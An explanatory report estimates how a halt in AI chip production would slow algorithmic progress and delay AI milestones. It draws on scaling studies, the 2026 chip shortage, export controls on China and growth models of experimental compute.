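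Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding other researchers' estimates for three untested improvements raised the total to about 76-fold. The rate Ho and colleagues found implies a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023.

Larger models accounted for much of the difference. Until 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The Transformer, which processes many words at once, then replaced it. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a low level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the scale of leading models in 2023 gives a 352-fold difference.

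A second change, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, gave another 3.7-fold improvement at that scale. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total improvement of 3,360-fold, and these two changes provide 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with about a millionth of the computation, the total might be only 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

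A known method can therefore seem to improve just because developers use it in larger models. If they had invented nothing after the Transformer and had only trained bigger ones, their efficiency compared with an LSTM would still have risen by about 63% a year, by the paper's estimate, even with no gain over the previous year's Transformer. If a halt stopped training runs from growing, this part of measured progress would stop too.

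Researchers without enough chips for large experiments might also overlook methods that show their full advantage only in large models. The Transformer, for example, had only a modest advantage in small models. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power, including those caused by chip supply, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

The evidence for such a broad conclusion is thin. The largest Transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than a leading model has, and Epoch AI notes that the curves have to be extended about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The experiments also leave out nearly everything developers have done since 2023, as well as improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that models had improved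 over the previous year without much growth in training computation. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading, although the total computing power available for experiments was still growing.

Developers would also adapt to a long halt. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected ever more chips. With a fixed number of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as some academic groups already do.

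The largest training run could also still grow after a halt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs. It could have made its largest run several times larger by giving up experiments. But developers can make this shift only once, and it would take chips away from the search for better methods.

### A model in which progress follows computing power

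The forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker includes the chips used for experiments as well as those used for final training runs. They measure AI capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

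In their model, the time horizon depends on the effective compute used in training. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is experimental compute, then

growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ describes how much faster researchers make progress when they have more experimental compute. If λ is 0.5, doubling the compute speeds up progress by 41%. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If β were zero, efficiency would keep growing at the same rate forever on a fixed amount of experimental compute. The model has no separate term for researchers, because it treats computing power as the bottleneck.

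#### The proof

Suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If efficiency grows too quickly, *A*^β rises faster than *E*^λ and progress slows. If efficiency grows too slowly, the opposite happens and progress speeds up. Growth therefore settles at the rate that keeps the two in balance:

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

The time horizon grows when either training computation or efficiency does. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If developers divide their computing power between experiments and final training in constant proportions, then

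growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computing power

The only remaining question is whether γ stays constant. OpenAI's research and development computing grew at a steady rate from 2018 to 2025, and the time horizon also grew steadily, so γ must have been constant if λ/β was fixed.

Halving the growth rate of computing power would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon. These are continuous growth rates, so halving 2.5-fold annual growth gives about 1.6-fold (the square root of 2.5).

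#### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to check whether γ is constant. Models in the same family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of training computation. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training computation on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

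A single slope fitted to 30 data points explained 90.6% of the variation, after allowing for different starting levels. Correcting for models trained on an inefficient amount of text for their size raised this to 94.9%. At this slope, ten times as much training computation gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The fit is good, but it shows how capability responds to training computation when methods stay the same. It doesn't test whether better methods depend on experimental compute, which is the assumption that matters most in a halt. Many of the time horizons were also inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

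#### The forecast delays

In OpenAI's own spending projections, computing power grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Using those projections, the model forecasts that AI agents will reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend had continued. The delay for 80% reliability is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If extra computing power also brings diminishing returns, as the flattening line suggests, nearer milestones are also delayed substantially. For example, AI would reach a time horizon of one week at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

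The delays are more informative than the dates, because the dates depend on a trend that ended in 2025 and on one company's plans. These delays are for a slowdown in which OpenAI still buys more computing power every year.

### Why a halt differs from a slowdown

The rule of proportional growth implies that if a halt stopped experimental compute from growing, algorithmic efficiency would stop improving. This is implausible, because researchers would still have all their chips and could still run experiments.

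The mistake comes from applying the rule before growth has settled at its new rate. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the adjustment period because computing power has been growing so quickly that half the adjustment takes only months. The adjustment takes longer when computing power grows more slowly. If λ is 0.5 and experimental compute grows 2.5-fold a year, half the adjustment takes about a year and a half. If experimental compute doesn't grow at all, efficiency growth keeps slowing but never quite reaches zero.

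The original equation still works in a halt. With *E* constant, the only thing that changes the growth rate is *A* itself. Set *A* to 1 when the halt begins, and let *g* be its growth rate at that moment. Then

growth rate of *A* = *g* / *A*^β

This means that *A*^β rises by the same amount, β*g*, every year. After *t* years, it equals 1 + β*gt*, so

*A* = (1 + β*gt*)^(1/β)

If training methods normally become 3 times as efficient each year, *g* = ln 3, or about 1.1. The table shows how much more efficient they would become during a halt for different values of β. The last row assumes that half the usual growth rate came from training larger models and disappears when the halt begins.

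| Assumption | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 3× | 27× | 243× |
| β = 0.25 | 2.6× | 11× | 32× |
| β = 0.5 | 2.4× | 7× | 14× |
| β = 1 | 2.1× | 4.3× | 6.5× |
| β = 0.5, growth rate halved at the start | 1.6× | 3.3× | 5.6× |

A one-year halt would slow algorithmic progress only slightly, unless much of that progress depended on larger training runs. With β at 0.5, methods would reach 80% of the efficiency expected without the halt after one year, 26% after three years and 6% after five. In the fifth year, efficiency would rise only about 1.4-fold.

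The value of β is uncertain, but it should be above zero because studies of software and AI generally find that ideas get harder to find. Two estimates put the ratio λ/β close to 1. If doubling research effort raises the rate of progress by 41%, λ and β are then both about 0.5. If it doubles the rate of progress, both are about 1, and a halt would slow progress more because researchers gain more from extra experiments and so lose more when the number of experiments stops growing.

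Chip failures would make little difference. If experimental compute fell by 5% a year, the three-year gain in the middle case would be 6.7-fold instead of 7-fold. Moving enough chips from other work to double experimental compute at the start of the halt would raise the gain to 11-fold, but would leave fewer chips for serving users or training final models.

In this model, a temporary halt sets algorithmic efficiency back but doesn't permanently slow its growth, which gradually returns to its old rate once experimental compute is growing at its old rate again. At the end of a one-year halt, with β at 0.5, algorithms are only about ten weeks behind where they would have been. If the supply of chips then stays a year behind its old path, algorithms eventually fall a full year behind too. Most of the delay appears after new chips start arriving, because researchers are still running smaller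 experiments than they would have been without the halt.

### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

A model driven only by experimental compute leaves out the people who choose the experiments, so Whitfill and colleagues tried adding human researchers, using an estimate from OpenAI data and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Because their equation is linear, stopping compute growth entirely would eventually reduce time-horizon growth by about 90%.

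That version assumes a particular balance between labour and computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a fixed number of chips. If it is below 1, the chips eventually limit progress however many researchers there are.

Suppose labour and computing power start equally important, and the number of researchers then rises tenfold while the number of chips stays fixed. With σ at 0.5, effective research effort rises 1.8-fold, and even an unlimited number of researchers could only double it. With σ at 2.58, effort rises 4.6-fold, and adding more researchers could raise it without limit.

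Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to that by using much more computing power per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. This method gave σ = 2.58.

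A second version of the model gave the opposite answer. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that researchers need to test ideas at close to the scale of the best models, so experiments need more compute as those models grow. They therefore counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but not statistically different from zero. A σ near zero means that extra researchers would contribute almost nothing without extra experiments.

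The data cannot show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the figures for experimental compute are mostly guesses. Whitfill and Wu set experimental compute at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI. The later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments suggests a much higher ratio. Even in the first version, a different way of calculating the price of compute lowered σ to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

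Under the second version, a halt in chip production would not necessarily slow algorithmic progress. The number of near-frontier experiments depends on experimental compute divided by the compute used for the largest training run. This ratio stays the same whether both grow together or a halt freezes both, so algorithms would improve as quickly as they would have without the halt. Developers would lose experiments only if they kept enlarging their best models on the same stock of chips.

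The effect of a halt on algorithmic progress therefore depends largely on why experiments need so much computing power. If researchers only have to keep up with the largest current models, their experiments would not need to keep growing after a halt. But if some discoveries become visible only at a scale nobody has reached, as the history of the Transformer suggests, a halt would prevent researchers from making them.

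Researchers might also find ways to learn more from each chip. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists better predictions from small experiments, software that runs experiments more efficiently, approaches that depend less on computing power, and improvements that need no experiments. Better predictions would be especially valuable because if researchers could reliably predict a result from an experiment a tenth as large, the same chips would support ten times as many experiments.

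### AI researchers on the same chips

Human researchers are hard to add quickly, but AI systems now do part of their work. These systems also need chips, so developers with a fixed stock have to divide it between running AI researchers and the experiments those researchers propose. Developers already face this trade-off. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months of 2026.

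Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that, excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, the efficiency of running models at a fixed level of performance roughly triples each year. At that rate, if a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers when a halt begins, they could run about 3,000 a year later, or about 2,850 if 5% of the chips had failed by then.

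The extra AI researchers would be no more capable than the first 1,000. A company could instead use the gain to run fewer but more capable ones, or keep the number constant and use the spare chips for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology on a fixed stock of chips: each chip does more research work, and AI can take over more tasks that only people could do. In its model, the tasks complement one another, so thousands of AI programmers would not make up for a shortage of people for the work AI still can't do.

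#### When would progress sustain itself?

Better AI could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI. If this feedback were strong enough, progress would accelerate without any new chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this possibility, known as a software intelligence explosion, in a 2025 report. In the usual model, it requires that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI reports that published estimates lie on both sides of this threshold.

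Those estimates come from years in which computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger training runs. But they also assume that efficiency improves only 3-fold a year, and a higher rate would raise the estimates. Epoch AI's survey considers both corrections and concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than its author used to think, but still possible.

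Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, with training computation and the number of human researchers fixed, AI progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point improvement in AI models on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by more than 15%. The index combines many benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Claude Opus 4.7.

Each point gained by AI models has recently raised productivity by at most about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's answers are probably much too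 high, but they also expect each point to have a larger effect as AI takes over more of the work.

At 9%, the feedback is 60% as strong as it must be to sustain itself, so it offsets 60% of the tendency for ideas to get harder to find. In the fixed-chip formula, that reduces β from 0.5 to an effective 0.2. Algorithmic efficiency would then rise 2.7-fold in one year of a halt, 13-fold in three and 41-fold in five. At 15%, β would effectively be zero, and algorithms would keep improving 3-fold a year with no new chips. Above 15%, they would improve faster and faster.

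This calculation assumes that the feedback stays just as strong throughout the halt. It could weaken if chips for experiments became the main bottleneck, or if AI researchers used up the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test of the second problem, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on a run. Improvements made by people cost more at first, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but returns on further spending fell much more slowly.

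## What has happened to AI progress when chips were scarce?

AI models have kept improving through every recent chip shortage, but the leading developers also kept getting more chips. Chip production has never fully halted, so no leading developer has had to make progress on a fixed stock for long. The closest comparisons are the chip shortage of 2026, the American export controls on China, and the slower growth in chip shipments after 2023.

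### The shortage of 2026

Rising demand caused the 2026 shortage, even as chip factories delivered more than ever. In 2024 and 2025, AI companies were more often short of electricity than of chips, but CNAS reports that chips became the tightest limit in 2026. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for the company's advanced production was about three times what it could supply. TSMC reportedly refused Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for extra capacity, and analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

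GPU rental prices normally fall as better chips come out, but Epoch AI reports that the hourly price rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. It thinks the most likely cause was demand from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose fast-growing revenue let them pay for much more computing.

Some later contracts were far more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, probably Blackwells, from October 2026, or about $11.50 per GPU per hour. In an August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey, the price of a Blackwell chip was $3.30 to $3.96 an hour. The contracts may differ in length and in what they include, so scarcity may explain only part of the gap.

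Customers felt the shortage mainly through limits on use. Anthropic, for example, tightened its limits on Claude during busy hours. According to CNAS, developers' other options are to raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or offer a worse product. Outsiders can't easily tell how much any leading developer cut its research, because companies rarely publish how they divide their chips between research and other uses.

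Progress in the best models had not clearly slowed by September 2026. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the top score would have risen from about 137, the score of OpenAI's o1-mini, to 165 in two years. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

This shortage is weak evidence of how a halt in chip production would affect AI progress. Companies had fewer chips than they wanted, but total computing capacity still more than doubled in a year. Developers had probably done much of the research behind the 2026 models before the shortage became severe.

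### How developers stretch a limited supply

A developer that can't buy enough new chips can rent them from a competitor, as Anthropic did from xAI (now SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX). In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for the whole Colossus 1 data centre and some of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equals nearly a quarter of the capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and a fifth of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the two sites. The deal moved chips to a company that could earn more from them, without adding to the world's total.

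Developers can also move chips between research and serving users. OpenAI gave research the larger share of its computing in 2024 but split it about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). With an even split, moving a tenth of all a developer's chips from users to research would give researchers 20% more computing and users 20% less. But users' payments help fund research, so the developer could not keep doing this.

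Old chips can stay in service longer. Meta said it would keep some older data centres running past their planned life because it could not buy new servers fast enough. Its immediate shortage was of ordinary memory rather than AI chips. IFP, an American think tank, judged that customers were still fully using the H200s already installed, although sales of new ones were low.

Usage limits during busy hours help operators keep more of their chips in use overall. Suppose a service needs all its chips at the busiest time but only 60% of them on average. If limits and off-peak discounts raise the average to 80%, the same chips do a third more work. Operators can also fill the quiet hours with research experiments.

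Smaller models let the same chips serve more requests. The computation per token rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses, so a model half the size can serve about twice as many requests. The smaller model will usually be less capable, although distillation can recover some of the difference.

Lower-precision arithmetic represents each number with fewer bits. A model with a trillion parameters fills 2,000 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter but only 500 at 4 bits, so the chips read a quarter as much parameter data for each token. The calculations also run faster if the chip has circuits for the shorter numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have such circuits for 4-bit numbers, but the H100 doesn't.

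These savings have limits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed to a quarter, but models usually lose too much accuracy much below 4 bits. Many developers already use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, so they would have made part of this saving before a halt began.

### How many chips could the leading developers take from others?

During a halt, a developer could keep increasing its computing power only by taking a larger share of existing chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20% of running capacity, as Epoch AI's earlier estimate suggests, taking all of it at the end of 2025 would have given them five to seven times as much computing power. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, so that increase would equal only 14 to 16 months of its normal growth.

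Epoch AI published more detailed estimates in September 2026. The table gives its central figures for five American developers, in millions of H100-equivalents. The figures count the chips each developer uses, whoever owns them.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 5.7× |
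| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 3.0× |
| All five | 1.47 | 6.13 | 4.2× |

The figures for OpenAI are among the most reliable, because the company has published how much electrical power its data centres can draw. Epoch AI had to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI labs and the rest of their business. DeepMind's total for 2025 could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

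OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of 12 to 16 million running worldwide. The next table compares the developers' totals with the worldwide total and shows how much they could gain by taking every running chip.

| Developers | Share of running capacity | Largest possible increase | Months of growth at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18–24% | 4.1–5.5× | 12–15 |
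| All five | 38–51% | 2.0–2.6× | 6–8 |

The limit is a little higher if it includes chips that customers had bought but not yet installed. OpenAI and Anthropic could then have reached 6.8 times their computing power at the end of 2025, which is about 17 months of growth.

In practice, they would gain much less, because other users would not give up all their chips. Google used about half of its AI computing capacity for cloud services in 2025. Roughly half of Meta's capacity ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and its advertising business takes in more than $200 billion a year. American companies would also have trouble renting the chips in China.

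Companies that own their chips have an advantage when chips are scarce. If Google had given DeepMind every AI chip it had running at the end of 2025, DeepMind's computing power would have slightly more than doubled. But some of those chips were serving Google's cloud customers, including Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. OpenAI's contracts typically last five years, according to SemiAnalysis, so a short halt might not affect its access. In a long halt, the chips' owners could demand much higher prices when contracts ended, or keep the chips for themselves.

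Each year, the leading developers also have less of the world's computing capacity left to acquire. The five in the table used chips equal to about 21% of all capacity sold by the end of 2024, and 31% of all capacity sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing power again in 2026. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold that year, the two companies will use 28 to 38% of running capacity by the end of it. Even if they then acquired all the rest, their computing power would grow only about threefold, less than a year's growth at their recent pace.

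### Chinese developers under export controls

For years, Chinese developers have worked with far fewer chips than their American competitors. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI companies had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's total. They rented about 1 million of these abroad. Another 900,000 came from Chinese chipmakers, and legal imports and smuggled chips each supplied a little over 450,000. OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

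The gap between Chinese and American models is smaller. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

The world had bought 2.8 million H100-equivalents by about the middle of 2024. By this crude comparison, China's computing power at the end of 2025 was a year and a half behind the world's. Its models lagged by less than half as long, so having fewer chips did not set them back in proportion.

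#### Has the lag disappeared?

Some reports from 2026 suggest that Chinese developers have nearly caught up. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 nearly erased the American lead in July. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see).

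Kimi K3 did much worse on hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, though the gap is six to seven months on its separate index of hacking skill. The lag may therefore have shortened, but how much depends on the task.

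Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a Stanford report that found a gap of only 2.7% between the top US and Chinese models. This percentage is hard to compare with a lag in months. On Epoch AI's index, for example, seven months of recent frontier progress is about 8 points, which is only 5% of GPT-6 Astra's score. That percentage would change if Epoch AI had numbered its scale differently.

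#### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling and foreign rentals left Chinese developers less short of chips than the export controls alone would suggest. Without these sources, they would have had less than half of ChinaTalk's total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about a third of the computing power inside China. The estimate's 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

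Rented chips are even harder to count. ChinaTalk estimates that there are 600,000 to 1.8 million, many of them in Southeast Asia. It doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, so the chips may have helped more with serving users than with training.

The restrictions also had large gaps at first. Until October 2023, Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions of its best chips that were only slightly weaker. It then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for running finished models, so the controls limited training more than use.

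#### Learning from the leaders

People often cite DeepSeek's V3 model as evidence that chips matter less than they seem to. The company reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. In testimony to Congress, the policy analyst Gregory Allen objected that these figures covered only the final, successful run and left out the hundreds of experiments from which DeepSeek learned what to do.

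The number of chips used for one training run is also a poor measure of a developer's total needs, because most of its chips go to experiments, failed runs and serving users. An H800 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025 could in principle have done the same amount of computation in under two hours.

Chinese developers could skip some of those experiments because American companies had already shown which approaches worked. They can also distil stronger American models, and American critics accuse some of them of doing so on a large scale. In a worldwide halt, the leading developers would also be short of chips, but they would have nobody ahead of them to copy. The Chinese lag therefore probably understates how much a worldwide shortage would slow progress at the frontier.

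#### Other causes of the lag

The number of chips may not explain all of the seven months. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Chinese companies would have trouble paying for as much computing as those two even if they could buy it freely, though a chip shortage may also be reducing their revenue.

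Chinese-made chips also take more effort to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

Scarcity has encouraged developers to adapt. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links chip restrictions to Chinese work on models that need less computation. It also reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and that developers have begun to train models on them. The scale is still small. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

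High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's output, which Epoch AI expects to be less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get at home in 2028, Huawei would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

Chinese developers' lag has stayed within the same broad range since 2023, as one would expect if their stock of chips is smaller but still growing. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers alone brought in three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. The controls therefore provide some evidence about the effect of having fewer chips, but very little about what happens when the stock stops growing.

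### Slower chip growth and faster AI progress

Progress at the frontier sped up even though Epoch AI estimates that growth in new computing capacity had fallen from about 6-fold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since then, while models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year.

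Individual models seem to support the idea that computing power had become less important. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train the largest language models had grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, but OpenAI probably used less to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about five months earlier.

Growth in shipments slowed, but the stock of chips still grew more than tenfold over 2024 and 2025. No developer had to work with a fixed supply, so we can't conclude that AI no longer needs more chips.

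The leading developers' computing power grew even faster than the world's total because they took a larger share of the chips. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later, a 17-fold increase. The computing power of all five leading developers grew about 4-fold in 2025.

OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 on fewer chips than GPT-4.5 and still run many more experiments to find out how, because its computing power for research and training more than doubled during 2025. It used about half of its total for these purposes that year, which comes to roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. At the end of 2024, it had only 386,000 for all purposes.

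Reasoning models also need extra computation that a count of training runs can miss. They may write thousands of tokens before giving a short answer, so each request takes longer to serve. Developers train them by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts, and every attempt uses chips. Researchers now also rely on AI agents for their own work. Epoch AI finds that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

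A lab's progress depends on research skill, training data and the choice of what to work on, as well as on how many chips it has. Meta's AI lab had almost as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as still trying to catch up. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 later scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index, although OpenAI had started the year with about 50% more computing power than Anthropic.

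A better test may come without a halt, when OpenAI and Anthropic run out of other companies' chips to rent. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together start with 20% of the world's computing power and increase their own computing power 4-fold a year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% of the total after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Their growth would soon have to slow to the world's rate. If AI progress slowed soon afterwards, that would be much stronger evidence that progress depends on a growing supply of chips.

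## How much later would AI milestones arrive?

At the baseline values, a lasting halt in chip production would nearly double the wait for each new AI milestone if algorithms kept improving at their usual rate. If better algorithms depend on having more chips, the wait would be longer, and the existing chips might never be enough for some milestones. A one-year halt would delay most later milestones by five months to a year, unless factories caught up afterwards.

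### Measuring the distance to a milestone

These calculations treat a milestone as an amount of effective compute. On the baseline trend, the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. A milestone is one trend-year away if it needs 7.5 times today's effective compute, and two trend-years away if it needs about 56 times (7.5²).

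In the fit from Whitfill and colleagues' scaling test, one trend-year of progress, or 7.5 times as much effective compute, makes an AI agent's time horizon about 2.5 times as long. By this rough estimate, the time horizon would grow from 16 hours to 40 hours, a working week, in one trend-year. Growing from 16 hours to a working month would take two and a half trend-years.

Nobody knows how far away the most important milestones are. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, lets users choose how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every task in the economy. The highest value allowed is 100 million times the lowest, a difference of about nine trend-years. The calculations below therefore give the delay for a milestone at a given distance, but they can't date any particular milestone.

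They also assume that the developer who reaches the milestone keeps a constant share of the world's chips and divides them between research and other uses as before.

### A halt that doesn't end

Suppose first that algorithms are unaffected. The stock shrinks to 95% of its size each year while algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 0.95 × 3 = 2.85-fold a year. The time needed to reach 7.5 times the starting level is

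ln 7.5 / ln 2.85 = 2.01 / 1.05 = 1.9 years

Every further trend-year takes another 1.9 years. A milestone two trend-years away would arrive after 3.8 years, which is 22 months late.

Now suppose that research depends entirely on experimental compute, which shrinks as the stock of chips does. In the earlier research equation, let β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) be 0.5 and λ (how much research gains from more compute) be 0.6. Experimental compute that grows 2.5-fold a year then produces the baseline rate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, because 2.5^(0.6/0.5) ≈ 3. The old trend is therefore as consistent with these values as with the assumption that algorithms improve regardless of compute.

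During the halt, the equation becomes

√*A* = 1 + 0.55 × *X*

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency compared with the start and *X* is the number of years of research, with each year counting for slightly less as chips fail. After 3.9 years, *X* is 3.7 and algorithms are about 9.2 times as efficient. With 82% of the chips still working, effective compute is 7.5 times its starting level. The milestone one trend-year away has taken 3.9 years.

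| Distance on the old trend | Algorithms unaffected | Research depends on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 1 year | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 18 months | 2.9 years | 10.5 years |
| 2 years | 3.8 years | never |

In the last column, each improvement in algorithms takes longer than the one before, and chip failures eventually cancel out the gains. Effective compute peaks after about 24 years at 31 times its starting level, well short of the 56 times needed for a milestone two trend-years away.

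A constant 5% failure rate is hard to believe over 24 years. If chips aged as in the earlier Titan example, with losses of 14% a year after the third year, effective compute would peak after seven or eight years at only about 8 times its starting level. The first milestone would take almost five years instead of 3.9. Faster ageing would matter much less if algorithms were unaffected, delaying the second milestone from 3.8 years to 4.0.

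If AI systems help with research, the result would fall between the two columns. The feedback estimated earlier from Anthropic's staff survey reduces β to 0.2, so developers would reach the first milestone after 2.5 years and the second after about seven. This is the most plausible of these cases for a halt of several years, though it depends on a survey that probably exaggerates the benefits of AI.

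### A one-year halt

If shipments resume where they stopped, the stock of chips follows its old path a year late. It settles at 40% of trend, and the missing factor of 2.5 is worth less than half a trend-year:

ln 2.5 / ln 7.5 = 0.92 / 2.01 = 0.45 years

If the halt doesn't affect algorithmic progress, later milestones arrive about five and a half months late. If algorithmic progress depends on compute, it eventually falls a year behind too, and so do later milestones.

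The table shows each milestone's delay to the nearest half month. The two right-hand columns assume that shipments return to their old trend as soon as the halt ends, which is unlikely after a year-long stoppage.

| Distance when the halt begins | Resume where they stopped: algorithms unaffected | Resume where they stopped: research depends on compute | Return to trend: algorithms unaffected | Return to trend: research depends on compute |
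|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.5 months | 8.5 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 5.5 months | 10 months | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |
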